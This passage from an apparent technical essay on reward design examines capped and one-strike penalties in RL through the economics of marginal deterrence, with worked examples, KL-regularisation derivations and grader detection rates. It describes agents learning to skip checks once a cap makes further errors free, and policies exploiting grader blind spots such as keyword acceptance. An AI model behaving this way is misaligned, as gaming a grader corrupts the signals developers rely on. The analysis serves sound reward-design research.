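| Top lowered slightly | 10 | 35 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Bottom raised to the top | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| Top lowered to the bottom | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100% |

Raising the penalty for the lesser crime from 10 to 15 deters ten people from crime altogether and moves another ten from the lesser crime to the greater. This leaves twenty fewer lesser crimes and ten more greater ones, so society gains if a greater crime does less than twice the harm of a lesser one and loses if it does more.

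Reducing the upper penalty from 40 to 35 also moves ten people to the greater crime, but it deters nobody. It therefore increases total harm if the greater crime is even slightly worse than the lesser one. Iyengar's model gives no deterrence argument for a cap, so a cap needs some other justification, such as steadier training or protection against a faulty grader.

The extreme cases differ even more. Once the greater crime's penalty, P_H, is too small for its gain (here, at most twice the lesser crime's penalty for twice the gain), nobody chooses the lesser crime, and whether a person commits any crime depends on P_H alone. Raising the lower penalty from 20 to 40 therefore has no effect, because at 20 it has already eliminated the lesser crime, and the same 40 people commit the greater one. When the lawmaker instead reduces the upper penalty to 10, people who had committed no crime start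 to commit the greater crime, and the number of greater crimes rises from 20 to 70. The Anglo-Saxon heir's case shows the same problem, since the fixed price was too low compared with what he stood to gain.

A reward designer can flatten a penalty scale by lowering the top or raising the bottom. Capping a penalty of 0.3 per error at a total of 1 lowers the top. Switching from that capped scheme to one-strike grading, where any number of errors brings a penalty of 1, raises the bottom, because the penalty for the first error rises from 0.3 to 1. The switch also gives the policy a stronger incentive to produce an output with no errors, which a cap alone does not. This may be a benefit, at least where the policy can avoid the first error.

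Multiplying every penalty by the same factor has a less certain effect. In the example, doubling both penalties to 20 and 80 widens the gap, cuts the number of offenders to 40 and eliminates the greater crime. But Iyengar points out that this depends on how much the extra punishment hurts. If each additional year in prison matters less to the offender than the one before, doubling all sentences can shrink the gap the offender perceives. For somebody with forty years left to live, doubling sentences of twenty and forty years removes most of the difference between them, because eighty years is hardly worse than forty.

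### The limits that wealth and lifetime impose

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) includes two limits on penalties that nobody chose: a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, and a prison sentence can't exceed the offender's life. Below those limits, marginal deterrence can be simple. Suppose each gallon of waste dumped in a lake does $100 of harm, and inspectors catch all dumping. A fine of $100 per gallon makes the polluter pay for the harm each gallon does. But a polluter who owns only $300 pays nothing more after the third gallon. If inspectors catch only half of all dumping, the fine has to be $200 per gallon to have the same effect, and the polluter's $300 covers only one and a half gallons.

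Becker's and Stigler's recommendations conflict because of these limits. If punishments could be increased indefinitely, a state could save money by catching very few offenders and still set a much harsher punishment for each worse crime. Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) make this point in *Marginal Deterrence at Work* about the standard model of marginal deterrence, which has to assume a maximum punishment because the problem would otherwise have a trivial solution.

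They also explain why a maximum penalty restricts the penalties for lesser crimes. Suppose an offender can choose among minor, moderate and severe crimes. Raising the penalty for moderate crime alone would push some offenders to severe crime, so the state must also raise the penalty for severe crime. The state can't do this if severe crime already carries the maximum.

The marginal penalties for successive errors add up to the total penalty, so under any cap their sum can't exceed the cap. If the cap is 1 and the penalty is spread evenly over forty possible errors, each error adds 0.025. If a designer instead penalizes each of the first three errors by 0.3, only 0.1 is left for all the others. Bentham made the same objection to great punishments for small offences.

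Polinsky and Shavell show what a state should do about this with an example of two acts that do $100 and $500 of harm. Everybody owns $1,000, and the state catches 40% of offenders. The highest possible expected fine is therefore $400, so the state can't fully deter the worse act. If each person had the opportunity for only one of the acts, the best fine for the lesser act would be $250, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. But if everyone can choose either act, the fine for the lesser act should be below $250. A lower fine draws some offenders away from the worse act, where they were doing more harm than they gained. It also tempts some people who would otherwise have done neither, but if the fine is only slightly below $250, these people gain about $100 from an act that does $100 of harm, so society loses almost nothing.

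This last step counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Becker did the same, and Stigler objected, asking what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone takes in murder, rape or arson. If the gains don't count, each person the lower fine tempts into the lesser act costs society the full $100, and the lower fine is worthwhile only if it draws enough offenders away from the worse act.

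### When detection can supply the gradient

Offenders respond to the chance of punishment as well as its size, so a state can also discourage worse crimes by pursuing them harder. If two acts each carry a $1,000 fine, but the police catch 10% of those who commit the lesser act and 50% of those who commit the greater, the expected fines are $100 and $500, so marginal deterrence remains even though the written penalties are equal.

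*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1989) shows that the need for graduated punishments depends on whether the state can set enforcement effort separately for each act. If general policing gives every act the same chance of detection, only harsher punishment can deter people from choosing a worse act over a lesser one. Punishments may then need to rise more steeply than they would if each person had only one harmful act available. If the state can set effort separately, the best punishments are all equal, and differences in effort discourage the worse acts. *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* (Wilde, 1989) likewise identifies shared enforcement costs as a necessary condition for graduated punishments across different crimes.

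Real enforcement usually mixes general monitoring with investigation of particular offences. An officer parked beside a road may notice littering, speeding or a driver running a red light, and can't look for one without seeing the others. Detectives investigating a murder work on that murder alone. Mookherjee and Png (1992), in *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, distinguished these two activities and recommended that the state rely on general monitoring for small offences, with fines that rise with the harm. For large offences, they recommended setting every fine at the maximum and investigating the worse offences more often.

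In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) analysed a case where the state monitors all acts at the same rate but can vary how often it prosecutes and how severely it punishes. They found that among less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the state should legalise some very minor acts. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on the relative costs of monitoring and punishment.

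In all these models, a flat scale of punishments is acceptable only if something else gives the offender more to lose from the worse act. A grader that applies one test with one detection probability to every error is like the officer beside the road. Once the penalty reaches its cap, the grader has no other way to discourage further errors.

### Objections to the proverb

Friedman and Sjostrom (1993) argued in *Hanged for a Sheep* that the economics is less clear than the proverb suggests. The possibility of a worse crime is usually a reason to punish the lesser one more lightly, so that offenders aren't pushed towards the worse one. But they found that it can also be a reason to punish the lesser crime more heavily. This might be the case if the lesser crime tends to lead to the worse one. For example, some burglaries turn violent when the householder wakes up, so a law that deters burglary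 also prevents that violence.

They found no necessary relation between the punishments for two crimes when the crimes are substitutes without being strict alternatives. Even where the effective punishment should rise with severity, the sentence itself need not, unless offenders are equally hard to catch whatever crime they commit. If the police solve 80% of murders and 20% of robberies, a ten-year sentence for murder has an expected length of eight years, and a thirty-year sentence for robbery only six.

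Another objection is that marginal deterrence can increase lesser crimes. To make armed robbery clearly preferable to murder, a state near its maximum punishment has to reduce the penalty for armed robbery, and some people who would otherwise have been deterred will then rob. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, studied when marginal deterrence is still worthwhile. They assume that an agency can't hire more staff at short notice. A tax office may intend to audit every return that claims more than $100,000 in deductions, but if too many people do so, it will miss some. Each offence therefore makes other offenders less likely to be caught. If every crime carries the maximum penalty, the same population can settle into either no crime or a wave of severe crime.

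Reducing the penalty for moderate crime makes both a crime wave and low crime harder to sustain, because moderate crime becomes more attractive relative to both severe crime and obeying the law. During a crime wave, hardly anyone still obeys the law, so the reduction can tempt few people into crime, while many severe offenders could switch to less harmful crimes. Bond and Hagerty prove that some reduction is always worthwhile in that situation. When crime is low, the reduction often does more harm than good.

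Their result suggests that the value of a graded penalty depends on how many offenders there would be anyway. In the earlier example, more than half of the forty-claim biographies contain an error. These have already passed the participation margin, so the penalties for later errors matter a great deal.

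## What an optimised policy does beyond the cap

Once a policy reaches the cap, further errors add no penalty, so its behaviour depends on their other effects. If each error also brings a benefit, such as saved time, training can push the policy towards making more of them. If further errors bring no benefit, the policy largely keeps its existing behaviour. The calculations here assume that the grader detects every error, and missed errors would change some of the results.

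### Errors that pay

Suppose an agent has to make twelve changes to a database and should run a check before each one. Skipping a check saves time and so raises the reward by g = 0.1. The grader deducts c = 0.3 for each skipped check, with the total capped at C = 1. An agent that skips n checks scores

S(n) = g × n − min(c × n, C)

| Checks skipped | Gain | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
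| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

Without the cap, every skipped check would lower the score by 0.2, and a policy that skipped all twelve would score −2.4. With the cap, the first three skipped checks lower the score by 0.2 each, the fourth changes nothing, and each one after that raises it by 0.1.

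The score is the larger of two straight lines: (g − c) × n, which falls, and g × n − C, which rises. Its graph is a V, and the highest point of a V is always at one end. The best policy therefore skips either no checks or all of them. With N opportunities, skipping everything scores g × N − C, which is above zero when

N > C / g

In this example, that means more than ten opportunities. The condition doesn't depend on c, the penalty per error. Raising c from 0.3 to 0.9 would penalise the first skipped check much more heavily, but an agent with twelve changes to make would still score highest by skipping every check.

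This all-or-nothing result assumes that the policy gains the same amount from every error. Bentham's hurried thief, who carries off things he can't use, gains less and less from each further theft. A policy whose gains shrink in the same way would continue past the cap and stop when another error would gain it nothing.

Training usually works by small adjustments, so the starting point matters as well. An agent that skips three checks improves its score by skipping two, whereas an agent that skips four improves it by skipping five. A language model adjusts probabilities rather than a number of errors, so suppose instead that it skips each check independently with probability q. One more skipped check then changes the average score by

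0.1 × P(at least 4 of the other 11 skipped) − 0.2 × P(at most 2 of the other 11 skipped)

This is zero when q is about 33%. Training lowers q if it starts below that value and raises it if it starts above. A competent model probably starts well below 33%, so small adjustments lead it towards zero errors even though skipping every check would score higher.

Small adjustments can also lead an agent to a worse policy. With eight changes to make, the best policy is to skip nothing, since skipping all eight scores −0.2. But an agent that starts with a skip rate above about 49% moves towards skipping all eight.

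When errors occur together, a policy can move directly from one end of the V to the other. Suppose that in one episode in a hundred, the agent concludes at the start that the checks are unnecessary and skips all twelve. That episode scores 0.2, while a careful one scores 0. In a GRPO group with seven careful episodes, the careless one has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, however small the difference in score. About 8% of groups of eight would contain such an episode, so training could reinforce the habit early.

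### Errors that bring nothing

If further errors neither gain nor cost anything, the reward gives no reason to prefer one output past the cap to another. The pull towards the reference model then settles the outcome, at least when the developer keeps the KL term. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best policy in that case. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of output y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and R(y) for the reward. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

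R(y) − β × (ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL penalties. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

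For any two outputs, the formula gives the odds between them:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

Two outputs past the cap have equal rewards, so the exponential is 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this result to explain why RL makes models' good answers less varied. They point out that lowering β doesn't change these odds, because β drops out of the ratio when rewards are equal. Bad answers with equal penalties also keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

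Suppose a reference model makes no errors in 60% of its outputs, 5 errors in 30% and 20 errors in 10%. The penalty is 0.1 per error, capped at a total of 0.5, and β is 0.2.

| Errors | Reference share | Reward with cap | Trained share with cap | Reward without cap | Trained share without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 94.8% | 0 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 30% | −0.5 | 3.9% | −0.5 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 10% | −0.5 | 1.3% | −2.0 | 0.0007% |

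The capped penalty reduces twenty-error outputs from 10% to 1.3%, because it lowers the reward for both kinds of bad output relative to a clean one. But among the outputs that contain errors, one in four still has twenty of them, as before training. Without the cap, the share would be about one in 5,400. The average number of errors per output falls from 3.5 to 0.45 with the cap and to 0.20 without it. In the economists' terms, the capped penalty still deters at the participation margin (whether an output contains any errors) but not at the severity margin (how many it contains).

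Halving β to 0.1 lets the reward move the policy further and cuts the share of outputs with twenty errors to 0.11%, but these are still one in four of the outputs with errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, under a KL penalty, every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability, so the share never reaches zero. The same is true with an uncapped penalty, although the share is then 0.0007%, which is small enough to ignore in many applications.

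A small gain per error is also enough to end the policy's indifference past the cap. Suppose each error in the example adds 0.02 to the reward, a fifth of its penalty. In a twenty-error output, the fifteen errors beyond the fifth then add 0.3 to the reward and nothing to the penalty, which multiplies the odds of twenty errors against five by exp(0.3/0.2), about 4.5. The trained policy produces twenty errors in 8.6% of outputs, hardly less than the reference model's 10%, and five errors in only 5.8%. Without the cap, each error would still lower the reward by 0.08 on balance, and twenty-error outputs would almost disappear.

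The KL term also softens the all-or-nothing result from the database example, because it makes the policy keep some probability on everything the reference model does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of training with an unreliable grader. Without the KL term, the share of bad outputs goes to 0 or 1, depending on the grader, but with any positive β it settles in between.

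What if the reference model nearly always passes the cap? *SAGE* (2026) has a theorem about tasks where success is rare, and it applies here as well, because adding a constant C to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With that shift, an output at the cap scores 0 and any better output scores up to C. If the reference model stays below the cap with probability p, then

distance between the best policy and the reference model ≤ (exp(C / β) − 1) × p

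The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of outputs. With C = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the factor in brackets is about 11. If one reference output in a thousand stays below the cap, training to the optimum can change the probability of any kind of output by at most about 1.1 percentage points. A model that makes many errors on a difficult task therefore improves little under a low cap, even if the developer optimises the reward perfectly.

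Many developers drop the KL term, but some of the pull towards the original model's behaviour may remain. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. In experiments with language models and robot controllers, it found that among the many solutions to a new task, RL favours those closest in KL to the original model. This finding concerns ties between successful policies. Outputs past the cap are also tied, but they are usually ones that training is meant to eliminate, so the tie between them can behave differently.

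### The learning signal past the cap

As in the earlier group of four answers, outputs past the cap all get the same advantage if nothing else in the reward differs. Suppose eight answers contain 1, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 errors, and each starts with a reward of 1 and loses the usual 0.3 per error, up to a cap of 1. The first answer scores 0.7 and the other seven score 0, so the first has an advantage of 2.65 and the rest have −0.38 each.

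The cap helps in this group. Without it, the advantages range from 1.39 for the best answer to −1.86 for the worst, and the answers with four, five and seven errors all have clearly positive advantages. Training would make a seven-error answer more likely because it scores higher than a twenty-error one. With the cap, only the answer with a single error has a positive advantage. The cap removes the comparison among bad answers but sharpens the contrast between them and the good one, which is a sensible trade as long as the group contains a good answer.

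If all eight answers are past the cap, every advantage is zero. When each answer has probability h of being past the cap, the chance of this is h⁸, which is 0.4% for h = 0.5 and 43% for h = 0.9. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for right-or-wrong rewards, p^G + (1 − p)^G for a group of G answers that are each right with probability p. Developers can choose prompts to avoid wasted groups, but a prompt the model never solves still provides no learning signal. Likewise, the model learns nothing about making fewer errors from a prompt on which its answers are always past the cap.

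With a KL term, a tied group still changes the policy, but only by pulling it towards the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on 190 mathematics problems for which a small model's 512 attempts had been either all right or all wrong, in which the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates. Some training recipes discard such problems or keep sampling until the results differ, and Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) object in *ExTra* that this throws out the hard problems. With a capped penalty, a recipe that discards tied groups would tend to remove the prompts on which the model makes the most errors.

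*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward component separately before adding them up. This preserves some distinctions that ordinary GRPO loses, but it can't distinguish between penalties that a cap has made equal.

Equal advantages do not mean that training reduces all kinds of bad output at the same rate. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training without a KL term in a simplified model that treats each outcome as a separate choice with its own adjustable score. If outcome i has probability p_i and advantage a_i (here, its reward minus the average reward), then

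rate of change of ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

Common outcomes get a stronger push because the policy samples them more often. Among good outcomes with equal rewards, the most common one therefore tends to pull further ahead. Past the cap, advantages are usually negative and the effect reverses. In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average reward is −0.2, so both kinds of bad output have an advantage of −0.3. The logarithm of the odds between five and twenty errors starts to change at a rate of −0.3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = −0.06. Under the same equation, both kinds eventually become rare, but the odds between them move from 3:1 towards 1:1, so twenty-error outputs would end up as nearly half of the bad ones, up from a quarter.

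A neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so training that discourages a five-error answer probably discourages some of the same mistakes in a twenty-error one. Answers with many errors could therefore become rare faster than the equation suggests. Answer length could have the opposite effect. The training objective that Jin and colleagues used for web applications divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so if two answers have the same negative advantage and one is twice as long, each token in the longer one is discouraged half as strongly. When the answers with the most errors are also the longest, this weakens the correction most for those answers.

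### Running totals in long episodes

Under a cap, the penalty for an agent's next error depends on how many it has already made. Its best action therefore depends on that count as well as on its current situation.

If the agent can tell what the total is, each error makes it more worthwhile to give up on the rest. In the database example, where a skipped check gains 0.1, the agent has to weigh the remaining opportunities against the remaining penalty:

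| Errors so far | Penalty left before the cap | Remaining changes that make skipping every check pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | more than 10 |
| 1 | 0.7 | more than 7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | more than 4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | more than 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 | any |

For an agent with nine changes to make, the best plan at the start is to run every check, because skipping all nine would gain 0.9 but incur a penalty of 1. If the agent forgets the first check by accident, skipping the other eight would gain 0.8 and add only 0.7 to the penalty, so the best plan is then to skip them all. A cap high enough to deter skipping at the start therefore no longer deters it after one accidental error.

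An agent that can't tell how many errors it has made must skip checks at the same rate throughout, as in the earlier calculation with the probability q. At a rate of 5%, it almost never reaches the cap, and one more skipped check lowers its average score by 0.197, compared with 0.2 without a cap. The cap therefore barely weakens the incentive to run checks, and the agent learns to run them everywhere, including in the rare episodes when it passes the cap.

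A language-model agent is probably somewhere in between. It usually doesn't see the grader's running total, but it sees its own earlier commands and any error messages, which are a fair guide to the total. It also doesn't need to know the scoring rule, because training can link careless behaviour to transcripts that already contain several failures.

This link may form slowly when all actions in an episode share a single advantage. If further errors gain the agent nothing, careful and careless actions past the cap lead to the same average reward. Training pushes on each kind of action in proportion to how often the agent takes it, and these pushes cancel out on average. They don't cancel exactly in any one batch, so behaviour past the cap can also drift at random. If further errors gain the agent something, careless episodes score slightly better and behaviour tends to drift towards carelessness.

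PPO's critic adds another difficulty. It learns from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation equals the reward now plus the value of the next situation. This works for a capped total only if the critic's input includes the running total. Otherwise, the critic averages over cases in which the next error adds a penalty of 0.3 and cases in which it adds none. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) points out that limits on an agent's behaviour don't always have the step-by-step structure a critic needs. Its algorithm trains the critic on a plain discounted sum of the penalties and uses the original limit only to adjust the weight on that sum.

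The formula for the best policy under a KL term needs care in long episodes too. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) has a counterexample in which the agent has only one possible action, and a fair coin then sets the reward at 0 or 1. Applying the exponential formula to whole episodes with β = 0.2 would give a 99.3% chance of the good result, as if training could bias the coin. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the formula applies separately at each step:

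π(action | situation) proportional to π_ref(action | situation) × exp(Q / β)

Q is the best total the agent can expect after taking the action, including deductions for any later departure from the reference model. Once the agent has reached the cap, the penalty is the same whatever it does next. If every action also leaves the agent equally likely to finish the task, Q is the same for all of them and the agent acts just as the reference model would at that point. If the reference model tends to go on making mistakes after a bad start, the trained agent does too. Because the reward for finishing the task still counts, the agent can also gain from errors that make finishing easier, and these no longer add to the penalty.

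### Whether a high enough penalty solves the problem

A designer could reply that the cap in these examples is too low. In the database example, raising the cap from 1 to above 1.2 makes running every check the best policy for an agent with twelve changes to make. If the policy never gets near the cap, the cap's effect on later errors hardly matters.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version of this argument. An agent tries to maximise a discounted total reward while avoiding a set of failure states, and the designer subtracts a penalty for reaching one. They show that a finite threshold p* always exists under their assumptions. With any penalty above it, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and also does the task as well as a safe policy can. When time runs in steps, a sufficient threshold is

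p* = [R_U × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_U is the highest reward per step once failure has become unavoidable, and T is the longest failure can then take to occur. R_out is the highest reward for any step that doesn't lead to a safe state, R_in is the lowest for one that does, and V_min is the lowest value of any safe state. The bracketed terms add up to the most the agent could gain by giving up safety, and dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of a delayed penalty.

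This delay can make the threshold very large. If rewards per step are between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ is 0.9, the threshold is about 2.1 for immediate failure, 23 if failure can take ten steps and 2,147 if it can take fifty. Poorly designed task rewards also raise the threshold. In one simulation, a satellite had to hold a certain height and received a reward of 1 for being near it at any speed. This reward required a penalty of 111 for crashing or drifting out of range.

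The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, bounded rewards, a limit on how long unavoidable failure can take, and an agent that starts where it can avoid failure entirely. It also assumes that failure ends the episode, so the agent can't collect more reward or do more damage afterwards. Massiani and colleagues remark that the result extends to failures that don't end the episode if the penalty also covers whatever the agent could gain later. But the extended theorem still concerns only the participation margin, which is whether the agent fails at all. It doesn't establish any incentive to limit the damage after a failure.

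The demand for zero risk also matters, as the paper's example shows. An agent can either stay where it is or take a reward and then fail, and the designer accepts a small risk of failure. The best policy within this limit takes the reward one time in ten. But the optimal policy always takes the reward if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture is equally good, so no penalty makes the designer's preferred policy the only optimal one.

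Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, drop the assumption that the agent can avoid failure entirely. In their setting the environment can be random, and a safe policy is one that makes the probability of failure as small as possible. They define the *Minmax penalty*, which is the reward to give at an unsafe state:

Minmax penalty = min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / K)

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards per step. D is the longest expected episode length under any policy that eventually ends the episode. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, a D of 100 steps and a K of 0.5, the Minmax penalty is −220. They prove that any reward below this figure makes every optimal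 policy safe by their definition.

They also state that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this seems too strong. Massiani and colleagues' satellite needed no penalty when it was rewarded only for reaching a safe target position, because the task itself led it away from failure.

The Minmax penalty is hard to calculate, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate it during training from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has predicted. They tested this in a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which any collision ended the episode. Agents trained with three standard methods, two of them designed for constraints, still collided fairly often. Agents trained with the learned penalty collided far less often but also earned less reward. In a small grid world, a very large penalty made training take longer.

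The Minmax penalty paper acknowledges that its method covers only unsafe states that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad. It suggests weighting the penalty by severity, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. Graduated penalties are therefore still needed. Because the episode ends at the first failure, further errors can't occur, so the method doesn't address how to discourage them.

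Both theorems describe optimal policies, and training may not find one. With the cap at 1.3 in the database example, the best policy for an agent with twelve changes to make is to skip no checks. But if the agent starts by skipping most checks, its score still rises with each further check it skips, reaching −0.1 when it skips all twelve. Tessler and colleagues need a related assumption to prove that their algorithm works, which is that a policy is already within the limit if small changes can't reduce its violations any further. A cap can break this assumption, because when a policy is past the cap in every episode, small changes have almost no effect on the penalty. Increasing the penalty's weight doesn't help, since it multiplies a slope that is close to zero.

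Their experiments also show that a fixed penalty can be unreliable even without a cap. They trained six simulated robots to move while using less than 25% of the available motor force. The smallest penalty weight left all six robots over the limit. A weight ten million times larger brought five of them under it, but the humanoid robot still used 30.5%. With that larger weight, the reward of one walking robot was 266, compared with 3,364 with no penalty.

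Errors that the policy can't avoid are the hardest case for this objection. In the earlier example of forty-claim biographies, each claim has a 2% chance of error and the cap takes effect at the fourth error. Multiplying the penalty and the cap by ten leaves the cap at the fourth error, so a fifth error still adds no penalty. The higher penalty may make the model more careful, and if that halved the error rate to 1%, the share of biographies that reach the cap would fall from about 0.8% to 0.07%. But a model that has confused two people with the same name may get thirty claims wrong at once, and the tenfold penalty gives it no more reason than before to stop at four errors.

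## Imperfect detection: how the chance of being caught changes the result

Graders miss many errors, and a missed error adds no penalty. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that automatically checked the quality of a working transaction agent caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed. The *detection probability* q is the chance that a grader notices a given error. When q is below 1, a cap becomes softer, because an output can already contain several errors and another one can still increase the penalty. But some patterns of missed errors have the opposite effect and create a cap that the designer didn't intend.

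### How missed errors soften a cap

Under one-strike grading with a full penalty of 1, an output escapes the penalty only if the grader misses every error in it. If the grader notices each error independently, the chance that it misses all k of them is (1 − q)^k, so

expected penalty for k errors = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The kth error adds q × (1 − q)^(k − 1) to this, because it matters only when the grader notices it and has missed all the others. Every further error therefore still costs something, but less each time. Suppose q is 0.2 and each error raises the reward by 0.05, perhaps by saving time:

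| Errors | Expected penalty | Added by the last error | Average score | Score if the grader catches everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.150 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.128 | −0.338 | −0.85 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 0.052 | −0.440 | −0.65 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.042 | −0.432 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.003 | +0.012 | 0 |

The eighth error is the first to gain more (0.05) than it adds to the expected penalty (0.042). As in the database example, the best policy is still to make every possible error or none. Making every error is better than making none once there are at least 20 opportunities, compared with 21 if the grader catches everything.

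The two graders differ much more in how they score a policy that makes a few errors. Removing one of three errors lowers the score by 0.05 with perfect detection, but raises the average score by 0.078 when q is 0.2, so small improvements can lead the policy back to zero errors. Outputs with more errors are more likely to receive the same penalty. In Shavell's model, the state deters worse acts in this way when all punishments are equal.

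The drawback is a weaker deterrent at the start, since the first error now adds 0.2 to the expected penalty instead of 1. A designer could follow Becker's reasoning and multiply the penalty by five to make up for the missed errors. The first error would again add 1 on average, and the fifteenth would be the first whose gain exceeds the expected penalty it adds. Rare detection with a large penalty can therefore deter later errors better than certain detection with a small one. But two identical outputs could then differ by 5 in reward, which makes training noisier, and a mistaken penalty would do five times the damage.

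Imperfect detection softens a cap on the total penalty in the same way. With a penalty of 0.3 per detected error and a cap of 1, the fifth error adds no penalty if the grader is perfect. When q is 0.2, the fifth error adds 0.059 to the expected penalty, nearly as much as the 0.06 from the first, and the twentieth still adds 0.019.

### Errors that a grader catches or misses together

All these figures assume that each error is detected independently. Suppose instead that the grader has a 20% chance of recognising the kind of error in an output, and catches every instance if it does and none if it doesn't. The average detection rate is the same, but under one-strike grading the first error adds 0.2 to the expected penalty and later ones add nothing. Making every possible error now gives a higher expected reward than making none once there are five opportunities for error, instead of 20.

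Real graders often have such blind spots. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) added faults to records of medical agents at work. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. For that fault, the marginal penalty is zero from the first instance, even without a cap. In *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well language models spot cultural errors, the six best models found 36–72% of linguistic errors but only 19–31% of cases where a text left out something culturally important.

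Adding more graders helps only if they miss different errors. The clinical study raised detection to 97% by combining a rule-based checker with a majority vote of language models. By contrast, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. If each grader had a 20% chance of noticing an error, at least one of nine independent graders would notice it 87% of the time, compared with 36% for two.

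A policy can learn to exploit a grader's blind spot but not its random misses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and built known flaws into the grader. Moderate random mistakes slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Another version of the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that accuracy in this experiment stalled at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader. The policy did not exploit a word that worked only half the time.

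### Graders that stop early or merge findings

Some graders stop at the first error to save time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a programming task for training. The program that runs the tests normally exits at the first failure, so an answer that fails one test gets the same result as an answer that fails all of them. The researchers had to turn off this early exit to reward answers for the share of tests they pass.

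Merging has a similar effect. In another of their tasks, the model writes short biographies, and a second language model is instructed to list at most 20 factual claims for checking, leaving out repeats and merging related claims. One example in the instructions combines a wrong birth year and a wrong death year for Marie Curie into a single claim. The second wrong date therefore adds no false claim to the count, and false claims beyond the limit of 20 may go unchecked.

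Graders may also undercount errors without being told to merge them. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) added known errors to reports on medical scans. The language models grading the reports found most of the false findings but undercounted the omissions when a report left out more than one real finding. A penalty designed to grow with each omission may therefore be capped in practice.

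### When one finding prompts a closer look

Detection can also become more likely as offences accumulate. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, argued that people and companies with a record are more likely to be caught the next time they offend. Police already hold a convicted burglar's fingerprints. Regulators inspect past violators more often because they expect to find more violations and already know how the business works.

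Suppose a pollution offence does $200 of harm, and the chance of detection is 20% for a company with a clean record and 30% for a company with one previous offence. A fine of $1,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm for the first company, but about $667 is enough for the second. Dana concluded that standard economic theory supports lower fines for some repeat offenders, although the law usually punishes them more heavily. The argument is strongest for hidden offences such as pollution and weakest for assault and murder.

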